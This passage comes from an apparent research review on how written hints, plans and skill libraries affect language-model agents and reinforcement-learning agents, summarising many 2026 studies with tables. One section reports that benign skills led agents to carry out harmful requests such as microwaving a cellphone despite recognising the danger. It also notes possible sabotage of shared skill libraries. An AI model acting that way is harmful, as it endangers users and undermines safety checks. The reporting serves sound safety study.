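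In their study with 12 novices, Woods and Seifi compared SkillComposer with a plain language model. Each person used both systems for three tasks.

| Task | System | People who succeeded | Average prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging objects | Plain model | 6 of 12 | 5.8 | 6:09 |
| | SkillComposer | 11 of 12 | 1.9 | 3:20 |
| Preparing a meal | Plain model | 11 of 12 | 8.2 | 6:10 |
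| | SkillComposer | 11 of 12 | 3.2 | 3:59 |
| Feeding a person | Plain model | 9 of 12 | 6.6 | 3:48 |
| | SkillComposer | 8 of 12 | 3.5 | 4:16 |

With the plain model, people had to break requests such as swapping a knife and a spoon into single steps, which SkillComposer could often do for them. SkillComposer did slightly worse at feeding, where people needed to make small corrections quickly but had to wait for each answer. Eleven of the 12 people preferred SkillComposer, but none of their ratings differed between the two systems by a statistically significant amount.

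The plain model had neither a checker nor a library, so the study can't show which one helped. The library also had little chance to grow, since people typed fewer than nine prompts on average with SkillComposer. The skills came from each user's own history, so nobody used a skill taught by someone else. Woods and Seifi expect that the language model may use its skills less well as their number grows.

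### Finding the right entry among thousands

Many language-model agents use *written skills*, files of plain-language instructions often named SKILL.md. An agent usually sees only each skill's name and a short description until it decides to open the file. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 34,198 skills from public sources. They ran 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a test set that includes suitable skills for each task, three times per setting.

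| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with an order to open them | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, to open or ignore | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The right skills mixed with others | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| The whole collection, including the right skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| The whole collection, without the right skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

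Opening the right skills raised Claude's success rate by 20 points, but the gain was less than five points when Claude had to find the same skills in the collection. Part of the problem was the search, since the best method put only 65.5% of the right skills among its first five results. Claude also left useful skills unopened. Even when it had only the right skills to choose from, it opened all of them in just 49% of runs.

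The top row probably overstates how much a shared library can help, because the skills in SkillsBench nearly spell out the solutions. At the bottom of the table, Qwen did worse with unsuitable skills than with none, as did a third model, Kimi K2.5. Those differences are two points or less and could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also let the agent try each task first and rewrite the skills it had found, which requires an extra attempt at every task. When the right skills were in the collection, this raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the right skills were missing, it raised Kimi's rate from 19.8% to 23.1% but didn't help Claude.

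Below the first split, natural programming avoids much of this problem by looking up entries by goal instead of by description. It can do this because CraftLite has a short, fixed list of goals.

### Similar entries cause more trouble than many entries

In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents libraries of one, ten, 20 or 30 skills, only one of which was right for the task. Agents picked the right skill less often with ten skills than with one, but adding more made little further difference. In most failures, the agent didn't open any skill. However, the extra skills were chosen at random, so few of them resembled the right one.

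*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how similar the extra skills were. With random extras, a search program ranked a right skill first 97.7% of the time in a pool of five and 84.1% in a pool of 100. With similar extras, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%. The program therefore made more mistakes in a pool of five with similar extras than in a pool of 100 with random ones.

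This matters for libraries with many contributors, who are likely to teach the same things in slightly different ways. The four clay entries share a hint, for example. Such overlaps are more likely in very large collections. *SkillZip* (2026) expanded a library from 200 skills to 100,000, and one search method's rate of choosing a similar but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2%. SkillZip's own method, which searches individual sections of the files, was less affected. Its first choice was right 78.3% of the time in the small library and 65.1% in the large one.

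Choosing the wrong skill doesn't always make an agent fail the task. When Jiang and colleagues let agents work with the whole pool, the share of opened skills that were right fell from 29.6% with five skills in the pool to 3.3% with 100, but the success rate stayed between 36% and 40%. Agents often opened several skills, including a right one, and related skills may have contained useful steps. The skills may also have made little difference at any pool size.

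### Which lessons carry over to other tasks

A skill that is easy to find may still not suit the next task. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared skills covering whole tasks with skills covering single subtasks. They tested 11 models on work with simulated apps, office documents and data. The agents wrote skills as text or code as they worked, and looked up five at a time for later tasks. The table gives average success rates.

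| What each skill covered | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

On average, skills from whole tasks made agents slightly worse, while skills from subtasks made them slightly better. The agents in the second row also worked through tasks one subtask at a time, which may explain why they did better even without skills. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues gave subtask skills to the whole-task agents. The subtask skills worked better than those agents' own whole-task skills on all three sets of tasks. The average differences are small and vary between models, but they support natural programming's practice of storing subtasks, such as the pickaxe and the clay, separately.

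Feng and colleagues suggest that a useful skill has to be close to some real task and relevant to many. They compute the similarity *c_j* between a skill's description and each of *N* tasks, and then multiply two scores:

utility = specificity × abstractness

A skill's specificity is the probability that it is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. "Cook something" would have low specificity. Abstractness is *e^H* / *N*, where *N* is the number of tasks and *H* is the entropy of the skill's similarities to them, converted into probabilities that add up to 1. It is 1 if the skill is equally relevant to every task and 1/*N* if the skill is relevant to only one, so "use the tomato in the left drawer" would have low abstractness.

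Agents that worked through subtasks succeeded on 22.8% of tasks when the skills they found had the lowest scores and 31.0% when the skills had the highest scores. This difference might arise because agents find higher-scoring skills for easier tasks, so the researchers also split a library in half by score and reran the same tasks with each half. The higher-scoring half gave better results.

People who reuse skills sometimes have to adapt them by hand. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,126 cases in which developers had changed skills copied from six popular collections. The developers rewrote procedures, tightened rules, translated instructions for other tools or languages, and changed descriptions so that agents would find the skills. A change in one part often required changes elsewhere. The sample leaves out people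 who used a skill unchanged, so it doesn't show how often adaptation is necessary. But someone with no technical training may find such changes hard to make.

### Keeping a shared library usable

The simplest protection is to test an entry before storing it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists several methods, including trial runs in an isolated environment, review by a language model, and formal proofs that a skill obeys safety rules. According to another survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), libraries with a real check usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes, although more checking isn't always better.

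Researchers could also use CraftLite to test whether each step is necessary by deleting it and running the rest. For the clay entry that gets sand twice, this would take eight extra simulations. Running each entry with several different starting inventories would reveal missing steps. In a real kitchen, such tests would take a lot of time and ingredients.

Later changes need testing too. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how agents kept revising a rule to suit the latest case. The rule was for extracting numbers from documents, and the agents changed it first to favor keeping units, then to drop units already stated in the question, and then again for currencies. Another skill grew to 2,930 words and 50 rules, some of which were about particular spreadsheet cells. *Skill-V* (2026) finds faulty skills by looking for cases where a skill's own success criteria don't match the actual outcome, and it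 saves a revision only if it passes a fixed set of checks.

Recording where an entry worked would help an agent avoid using it in the wrong place. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an agent may repeat a skill learned from one success in a situation it no longer fits. They recommend recording where each stored item came from and where it applies, and keeping a way to undo its effects. In the 435 works they surveyed, they found much more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it. Deciding what to record is difficult. A taco lesson marked as valid only in the first kitchen would be useless in the third, while one with no conditions might make the robot look for ingredients that aren't there.

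Old entries also need to be removed, because a skill that once helped can later hinder the agent. *SkillForge* (2026) finds that this happens mainly when the skill is too rigid. But the benefit of removal depends on how reliably results are judged. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, deleting cases that had led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the check was reliable. When a language model judged the results, the same method lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

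Choosing which entries to keep by how often agents use them is easier, but it can discard knowledge that someone will need again. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that removing the least-used skills gradually eroded abilities that earlier tasks relied on. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system that deletes a skill after five rounds without use. Suppose CraftLite deleted any recipe that five players in a row hadn't used. With two equally likely recipes per item, the chance that five players all have the same one is 1 in 16. Even if every player made all 25 items, the library would lose one or two recipes on average after the first five players. Half of future players would need each lost recipe.

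The same system merges skills with very similar descriptions. In CraftLite, this could merge the two ways of making a stick, but natural programming needs both.

Human review can catch faults that automatic checks miss, but it takes time. The strict check in Xiong and colleagues' experiment simulated a human reviewer who always knew the right answer. For the hospital agent, a real reviewer would have had to judge 2,392 answers. Reviewers also have to look for deliberate sabotage, since anyone who can add to a shared library can add something harmful.

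A non-expert can often tell whether a result is what they wanted, but is less likely to spot a hidden assumption in the stored steps. Even experts may have trouble reviewing changes to written skills. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adaptations added security-sensitive content, which reviewers could easily overlook because it was in prose instead of code. The developers' notes usually described what a change did but not why they needed it, so a reviewer would have to read the change itself.

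## Language-model agents that follow written guidance

Natural programming uses a hint to decide which plans to test first. A language-model agent uses guidance more directly, because the hint, plan or skill becomes part of the text that the model reads before choosing each action. Developers call this text the model's context, though "context" can also mean a starting situation and its rules.

Such an agent is a policy. If *x* is the request, *k* is the guidance and *h_t* is everything that has happened up to step *t*, the model gives each possible next action *a_t* a probability:

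P(*a_t* | *x*, *k*, *h_t*)

The agent then carries out an action drawn from these probabilities. There is usually no systematic search over alternatives, and often no goal test.

In the earlier example with 8,000 possible plans, a planner with a good hint needed 20 tries on average. With the same hint, an agent that acts on the first plan it draws would succeed one time in 20. Language models have learned a lot about common tasks, so their odds are usually better. Still, when guidance makes the right action less likely, the agent acts wrongly more often, whereas a planner would only search for longer.

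Most research on this kind of guidance uses plans and skills written by developers or other models, so applying its findings to non-experts' hints is an inference. Models stronger than the ones in these studies have also come out since.

### Eight versions of one plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 16,991 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real software. The agents used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run code. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. SWE-agent cannot enforce this plan, so the model can ignore it.

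Most runs used 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a public test set. With the standard plan, Devstral-small fixed 64.8% of the bugs, GPT-5 mini 56.3%, DeepSeek-R1 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3 38.4%. The researchers then tried seven other versions.

| What the agent received | Success compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Lower for all four |
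| No validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Extra phases for running the software's existing tests, at the start and end | Slightly lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, clearly lower for DeepSeek-V3, very low for DeepSeek-R1 |
| An extra phase for summarizing the changes | Much lower for DeepSeek-R1, about the same for the others |
| Reproduction after the code change | Slightly higher for DeepSeek-V3 (196 bugs instead of 191), lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
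| The standard plan, repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

DeepSeek-V3's small gain from the new order disappeared when the researchers kept only the bugs for which repeated runs with the standard plan had given the same result.

Running extra tests at the start is good practice among programmers, and Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did it without being told. DeepSeek-V3 did not, and when the plan added these tests, it got long test reports early and turned to problems with the test setup instead of the bug. Sensible advice can therefore hurt an agent that doesn't normally work that way.

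### A plan with a gap can be worse than no plan

The performance of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small dropped little without a plan, but clearly more with a plan that left out the reproduction phase. They also wrote a test for the bug less consistently with that plan than with none. They seem to have treated the plan as complete, which made them less likely to write one.

A missing step in a hint could have the same effect. A robot that would normally fry meat might serve it raw if told only to "combine the meat with the salsa."

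DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence about the effects of bad plans. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase and 413 runs with the extra summary, it wrote commands in a format that SWE-agent couldn't run. A summary at the end has little to do with fixing a bug, so the changed instructions seem to have disrupted how the model used the software, whatever the quality of the plan.

Even the standard plan sometimes kept agents from fixing bugs. Across the four models, agents fixed a bug without a plan but failed with one in 96 cases, 31 of which remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance variation. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect test, and the agent kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of these fixes may have been in the models' training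 data.

### Following the plan and succeeding

The researchers also scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. Order is the largest share of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases, planned or not. Suppose an agent writes a test before finding the code, completes the other two planned phases in order, and adds one unplanned phase. Its coverage is 1, its order 3/4 and its fidelity 4/5, so its compliance is about 0.84.

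| Model | Compliance when it fixed the bug | Compliance when it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Overall, close compliance was a poor predictor of success. On the hardest bugs, two models showed a wider gap in compliance between successful and failed runs: 0.88 against 0.64 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.83 against 0.68 for GPT-5 mini. But failed runs may have scored lower because agents that got stuck early never reached the later phases.

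Success fell when the researchers removed the plan, which is the better evidence that it helped. DeepSeek-R1's success fell the most, although it was one of the models that followed the plan least closely. Guidance can evidently improve an agent's work even if the agent doesn't carry out every step.

### Skills from experts and from the agents themselves

A plan like SWE-agent's contains little that a good programmer wouldn't already know, but written skills can add specialist knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, with and without skills relevant to each task. A program checked every result. Contributors took the skills from public collections or their own experience, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution.

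Skills made agents do worse on 16 of the 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, and on 13 of the 87 tasks in the latest. For the latest version, the researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

With three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills before attempting each task.

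| Model and harness | Success without skills | Change with contributors' skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some of the skills the agents wrote were wrong but stated confidently. In other cases, the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the quality of the text alone, but it does show that more instructions don't necessarily help.

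Shorter skills tended to work better. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, and the most comprehensive by only 0.7. The skills were for different tasks, so length may not be the cause. Even a short skill usually contains much more than a hint. The median skill file in public collections is 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, while the hint "make clock with gears and cables" is six words.

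A skill's value also depends on the agent. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 87 tasks with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, each in three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Some of this may be chance, but in the run records, agents also struggled with procedures they couldn't carry out or adapt. If the same is true of hints, one that worked with a friend's robot may hinder a different robot.

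The most relevant skill does not always help most. Cheng and colleagues ranked skills from public collections by their relevance to each of 23 tasks. In 23% of comparisons, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top one. Choosing skills that covered the operations a task required raised the success rate by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, only a little more than one task in 23.

### How many tasks guidance breaks

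An average gain can hide many new failures. If guidance helps an agent solve 20 new tasks but makes it fail 10 it could already do, the average shows only the net gain of 10. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) counted both the gains and the losses on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

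| | Newly solved with skills | Newly failed with skills | Share of gains offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury questions | 122 | 81 | 66% |
| Spreadsheets | 431 | 243 | 56% |
| Total | 553 | 324 | 59% |

Language models had written the libraries after studying the agents' failures without skills. This should have given the skills an advantage on these tasks, but every library still caused at least one new failure.

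However, some of these changes must be chance, because each agent had only one attempt per condition. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, with or without skills, comparing two runs would show about 25 newly solved tasks and 25 newly failed ones. Chance increases both totals, so the net gain of 229 is more reliable than either. Only three of the 18 comparisons between a library and no skills showed a clear difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and all three were improvements by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

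At least 32 of the 243 new spreadsheet failures were grading errors, because the grading program couldn't calculate certain correct formulas. The true losses from using skills are therefore probably smaller than 59% of the gains, though how much smaller can't be determined from the study.

### Misread inputs, unopened skills and missing checks

Tank and Nama found that in 59 of the 81 new failures on the Treasury questions, a skill led the agent to use the wrong information. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 found 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed a procedure for navigating the documents, took 949 as the figure for 1934, and subtracted correctly to get 542.

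In another 14 cases, the agent seems to have been influenced by skills it never opened, whose names and descriptions stay in the model's input throughout a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about customs duties correctly without skills, then gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, though it opened none of their skills. Tank and Nama link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. But the agent may usually get this question wrong, and its single run without skills may have been lucky. Repeated runs would show whether this was the case.

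The third cause is that following a procedure can make the agent skip a check it would otherwise have made. The evidence is thin, with only three cases, all of which also involved misread information. A related example shows how this could happen. A question asked for the absolute size of a percentage change, which was 4.815, but the agent with skills answered −4.816. Rereading the question would have caught the minus sign.

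One of the researchers assigned all these labels, so another person might have divided the cases differently. But if misread information is the main problem, the agent needs to know which table, date or definition the person means, and a better list of steps won't fix that.

### Relevant skills that lead to wrong details

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with different skills or none. They identified 307 cases in which a skill appeared to cause problems. The agent failed the task in 125 of these cases and succeeded at a much higher cost in the other 182.

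| What went wrong in the failed tasks | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent carried out a requirement incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a requirement | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent used an unsuitable software setup | 13 |
| The procedure kept the agent from finishing | 4 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

The skills were rarely off topic. In 86 cases (the first, second and fifth rows), a skill that seemed relevant led to a fault in the work itself, almost always a requirement that the agent got wrong or left out. For example, one task required an agent to make four kinds of setting adjustable. The skill's example included only three, and the agent left out the fourth. A robot might make the same mistake if someone asks for a spicy salsa and adds, "I usually make mine with tomato, onion and lime," which is helpful but leaves out the chili.

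The word "harmful" is too strong for many of these cases. The agent succeeded without a skill in only 38 of the 125 failures. In the other 87, it succeeded with a different skill, so the first skill may just have been less useful. Faults in the work itself account for 69 of those 87 cases but only 17 of the 38. The sample shows how skills can go wrong, but not how often, because the researchers selected these cases for their bad outcomes.

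In 182 cases, the agent succeeded, but its running time and the amount of text the model processed both increased, and at least one more than doubled. The most common cause, found in 67 of these cases, was too much checking after the agent had finished the main work. Guidance can therefore displace a useful check in one task and add needless checks in another. A fixed goal test avoids both problems because it runs whatever the guidance contains.

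### Harmless skills can make unsafe actions more likely

Guidance that helps an agent do ordinary work can also help it carry out a harmful request. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills that contained no harmful instructions. In one example, someone asks a household agent to microwave a cellphone. Without skills, the agent recognizes the danger and refuses. With skills that give general instructions for household tasks, it still recognizes the danger but microwaves the phone.

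The researchers tested five fairly small models: Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano. The tasks involved online services, computer work and a simulated home. Skills raised the average success rate on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. The second figure covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't mean that agents became more dangerous on ordinary tasks.

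| Text added to the agent's input | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 39.1% |
| Randomly chosen harmless skills | 43.4% |
| Harmless skills relevant to the request | 53.4% |

Relevance mattered more than length. Skills from experts had a similar effect to skills that models had extracted from successful runs. The increase could come from greater ability, less caution or both. Ability could matter because an agent must be able to operate a microwave to misuse it, but the cellphone agent also stopped refusing, which suggests less caution.

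Step-by-step procedures seem to be a large part of the problem. Removing them from Qwen3-30B's skills while keeping the descriptions cut the share of unsafe responses by 7.7 to 19.4 percentage points, depending on the type of task. A hint that names sub-goals without explaining how to reach them might therefore carry less of this risk, but the researchers did not test such hints.

Testing skills only on harmless tasks doesn't remove the danger. Over 100 rounds of revision, the researchers kept changes that improved performance on those tasks. Success rose by a further 9.6 points, and unsafe responses rose by 4.9 points.

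A goal test wouldn't help either, because a plan to heat a cellphone in a microwave passes if that is the stated goal. Zhang and colleagues instead had a program review each action for safety before the agent carried it out. With Qwen3-30B, this reduced unsafe responses from 86.7% to 44.0% in the simulated home and from 30.7% to 6.9% on tasks with online services. The agent completed fewer harmless tasks than with skills alone, but more than with neither skills nor the safety check.

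People can make dangerous requests without meaning harm. For example, someone might ask a robot to warm salsa in a metal bowl without knowing that metal shouldn't go in a microwave. Clear advice on how to use the microwave could make the robot more likely to comply.

### Giving agents sub-goals they can check

Developers can give a language-model agent some of the structure that a planner has. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) divided tasks on live websites into sub-goals. One task was to find the nearest branch of a shop and set it as the user's home store. After the agent worked on a sub-goal, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. If the agent kept failing, it could revise its plan once.

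One round of revision substantially improved both sub-goal completion and overall success. But even with an accurate plan, the main bottleneck was carrying out the sub-goals through clicks, typing and other actions, so a good hint has limited value if the agent can't complete the parts it names. Aghzal and colleagues found the same pattern with each of the small models they tested, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

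The plans drawn from experts' annotations averaged about three sub-goals, while those that GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary language averaged 5.5. The model often split one human step into several, and 29% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. A person's broader breakdown leaves more for the agent to work out but contains fewer unnecessary steps.

The content of the guidance for each part of a task also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared different ways of organizing the same skills on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. Giving each stage an objective worked better than giving only the order of the skills. Showing which results each stage needed from earlier ones helped further, mainly on tasks with five or six skills. This supports telling an agent what each part should achieve, as a sub-goal does, and not just what comes next.

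### What a non-expert might add

None of these studies used hints from people without technical training. Some effects depend mainly on how an agent uses text, so they could occur whoever wrote it. An agent could copy a novice's incomplete example just as it copies a developer's. The gains from specialist skills are less likely to carry over, because a novice may lack the knowledge that made those skills useful.

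But a non-expert often knows things the agent doesn't. Someone who has never programmed a robot may know which shelf holds the salsa and which guest can't eat meat. An office worker may know that "last year's figures" means the revised ones. If misread information causes as many failures as Tank and Nama's results suggest, "use the revised figures" could help more than another procedure for reading tables. That hint could also do more damage if the person is wrong, because the agent may use those figures without questioning them.

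Like the CraftLite experiments, the work here does not compare three conditions: people's own hints, no hints and false hints. Running this comparison with and without a goal test would also show how much of the harm from a false hint the test prevents.

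## Training an agent on hints

A language-model agent that reads a hint while it works has to read it again for the next task. Training can make the effect of a hint last, even a wrong one, because it changes the agent's policy. Developers can turn hints into rewards, show them to the agent during practice, or coach the agent through a task and train it on the result.

### Turning a hint into a reward

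In reinforcement learning, an agent often gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. If it rarely gets there by chance, it has almost nothing to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards for progress along the way, but choosing them is difficult, especially for non-experts. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) had crowd workers write instructions in ordinary sentences and used a program to turn them into rewards.

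The researchers used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. First, they trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence matches a player's actions. Crowd workers watched three-second clips of people playing and wrote an instruction for each one. After the researchers threw out useless answers such as "Good game!", they had 6,870 instructions. The network learned to distinguish clips paired with their own instructions from mismatched pairs.

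The researchers then set 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal, and crowd workers wrote three instructions for each task based on an example route. As the agent practiced, the network repeatedly estimated how well the agent's actions matched the instruction. The agent got a small extra reward when the match improved and a small penalty when it got worse.

After 500,000 steps of practice, agents with instructions had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 for agents without instructions. The instructions clearly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on one, and made no clear difference on three. The final policies were better with instructions on eight tasks and not clearly different on the other seven.

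The network's input was how often the agent had used each action, with no information from the screen. "Jump over the skull while going to the left" therefore became a reward for jumping and moving left, wherever the skull was. The network also couldn't distinguish jumping before climbing from jumping afterwards, although the order of the steps is often the point of a hint. The experiment shows that people's sentences can steer an agent toward useful actions, but it provides little evidence about hints that break a goal into steps.

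### Why a wrong reward need not spoil the goal

Goyal and colleagues used a method called *potential-based shaping*. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), the state's potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

*γ* is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In the Atari experiment, the potential was the network's probability that the actions matched the instruction minus its probability that they didn't. The potential depends on the agent's past actions, so the state must include a record of them.

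The extra rewards mostly cancel out. Over *T* steps, their discounted sum is

*γ^T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s_0*)

If a finished task has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s_0*) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. The same is true if the agent goes on forever, because *γ^T* shrinks toward zero. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the potentials are bad.

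Suppose the taco robot starts at the fridge with the meat already in its gripper. It can wait there or go to the counter. At the counter, it can make the taco, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or go back to the fridge. Someone who thinks the meat is still in the fridge says, "Get the meat from the fridge."

One way to use this hint is to pay a flat bonus of 0.5 each time the robot returns to the fridge. Another is to give the fridge a potential of 0.5 and the other two states a potential of zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are:

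| What the robot does | No hint | Flat bonus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the counter and makes the taco | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Goes back and forth forever | 0 | 2.37 | −0.50 |
| Waits at the fridge forever | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

With the flat bonus, the robot does best by going in circles and never making a taco. Any bonus above 0.19 causes this. With the potential, returning to the fridge adds 0.45 but leaving it subtracts 0.5, so every round trip is a small net loss. All three totals are 0.5 lower than without the hint, and making the taco is still the best choice.

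This guarantee covers which policy is best, but a wrong hint can still delay the robot in finding it. Until the robot has made a taco, the only rewards it has received favor the fridge. Suppose it picks the action with the better immediate reward 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, and treats an action it hasn't tried as worth zero. It then needs 420 steps on average to make its first taco, compared with six if it chooses at random. With a correct hint that gives the potential to the counter instead, it needs about two.

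A learner that looks beyond the next reward would lose less time than this. But a training run has a limited budget and could end before the robot has recovered from the hint. The guarantee is therefore consistent with instructions slowing the agents down on the Atari task. It also covers only the reward the agent already had, so it can't help if the stated goal is wrong.

### Hints an agent can learn to ignore

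A more cautious approach is to show the agent a hint, give it no reward for obeying, and let it find out whether the hint is useful. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, tried this with a language model as the adviser. The agents practiced in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds. Every five or ten steps, the language model received a text map, the agent's recent actions and the task, and suggested what to do next. The agent's observation became

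*o′* = {*o*, *h*, *h_avail*}

where *o* is what it would normally see, *h* is the hint, and *h_avail* is 1 if there is a hint and 0 if there isn't. For comparison, some agents received perfect hints from a planning program. The table shows success rates after training.

| Task | No hints | Model's hints every 10 steps | Model's hints every 5 steps | Perfect hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
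| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, agents reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 steps with hints, compared with 1.08 million without them. On the door task, they reached it after 400,000 steps with hints and 475,000 without.

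The improvement on the hardest task, from 17.2% to 29.5%, is the main result, but it looks fragile. It almost disappeared when the hints came every ten steps. It was also much smaller when the agents could read a description of their task. In that case, agents with hints succeeded 20.4% of the time and those without succeeded 15.9% of the time.

Jain and Grossmann also checked 30 of the model's hints by hand. The model suggested the best action in 73% of them and read the map correctly in 76%. When it read the map correctly, its reasoning was sound 84% of the time. With so few hints checked, the true share of hints that suggest the best action could easily be from about 56% to 86%.

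On the door task, perfect hints raised success by 22 points, while the model's hints raised it by less than one. The model's mistakes apparently didn't make the agents do worse, but the agents couldn't pick out enough of the good hints to benefit much.

An agent can learn how much to trust a hint if it has other evidence to compare it with. Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, and its hints have been right 73% of the time. That makes the odds about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the door the hint names. The robot should follow the hint if its own experience makes it 60% sure of the other door (1.5 to 1), but ignore the hint if it is 80% sure (4 to 1).

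But this weighting suits only the adviser the robot trained with. If a new adviser's hints are right half the time, no better than guessing, the robot will rely on them too much until it gets more training.

### What happens when the advice gets worse

Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents on worse advice than they were trained on. The agents worked in four simulated environments, including household chores, a game about delivering a message past enemies, and a robot arm. They learned from recordings of an imperfect agent. At each step of a recording, a program compared that agent's action with an expert program's choice and added feedback. Some of the feedback was about the past, such as a comment that the agent had gone the wrong way, and some recommended the next action.

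| Feedback in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.95% |
| Past and next actions, in fixed wording | 47.81% |
| Past and next actions, reworded in many ways by GPT-4 | 57.95% |

Varying the wording of the feedback helped as much as adding the feedback did. This is encouraging for teaching by non-experts, who are unlikely to phrase things in a standard way. Richer feedback also helped agents learn new tasks. After five or ten examples, agents with both kinds of feedback could do about as well as other agents did after 20.

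GPT-4 also gave the agents feedback during the tests, so the scores don't measure what the agents could do alone. It stood in for a human teacher and had access to the expert program's choices. When Xi and colleagues removed this help, the agents did about as well as those trained without language, and better in some environments. Much of the 20-point gain therefore seems to have come from using advice during the test.

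The researchers then gave the agents redundant, irrelevant or misleading feedback at every step, some of which named the wrong action or object. The agents still did about as well as those trained without language.

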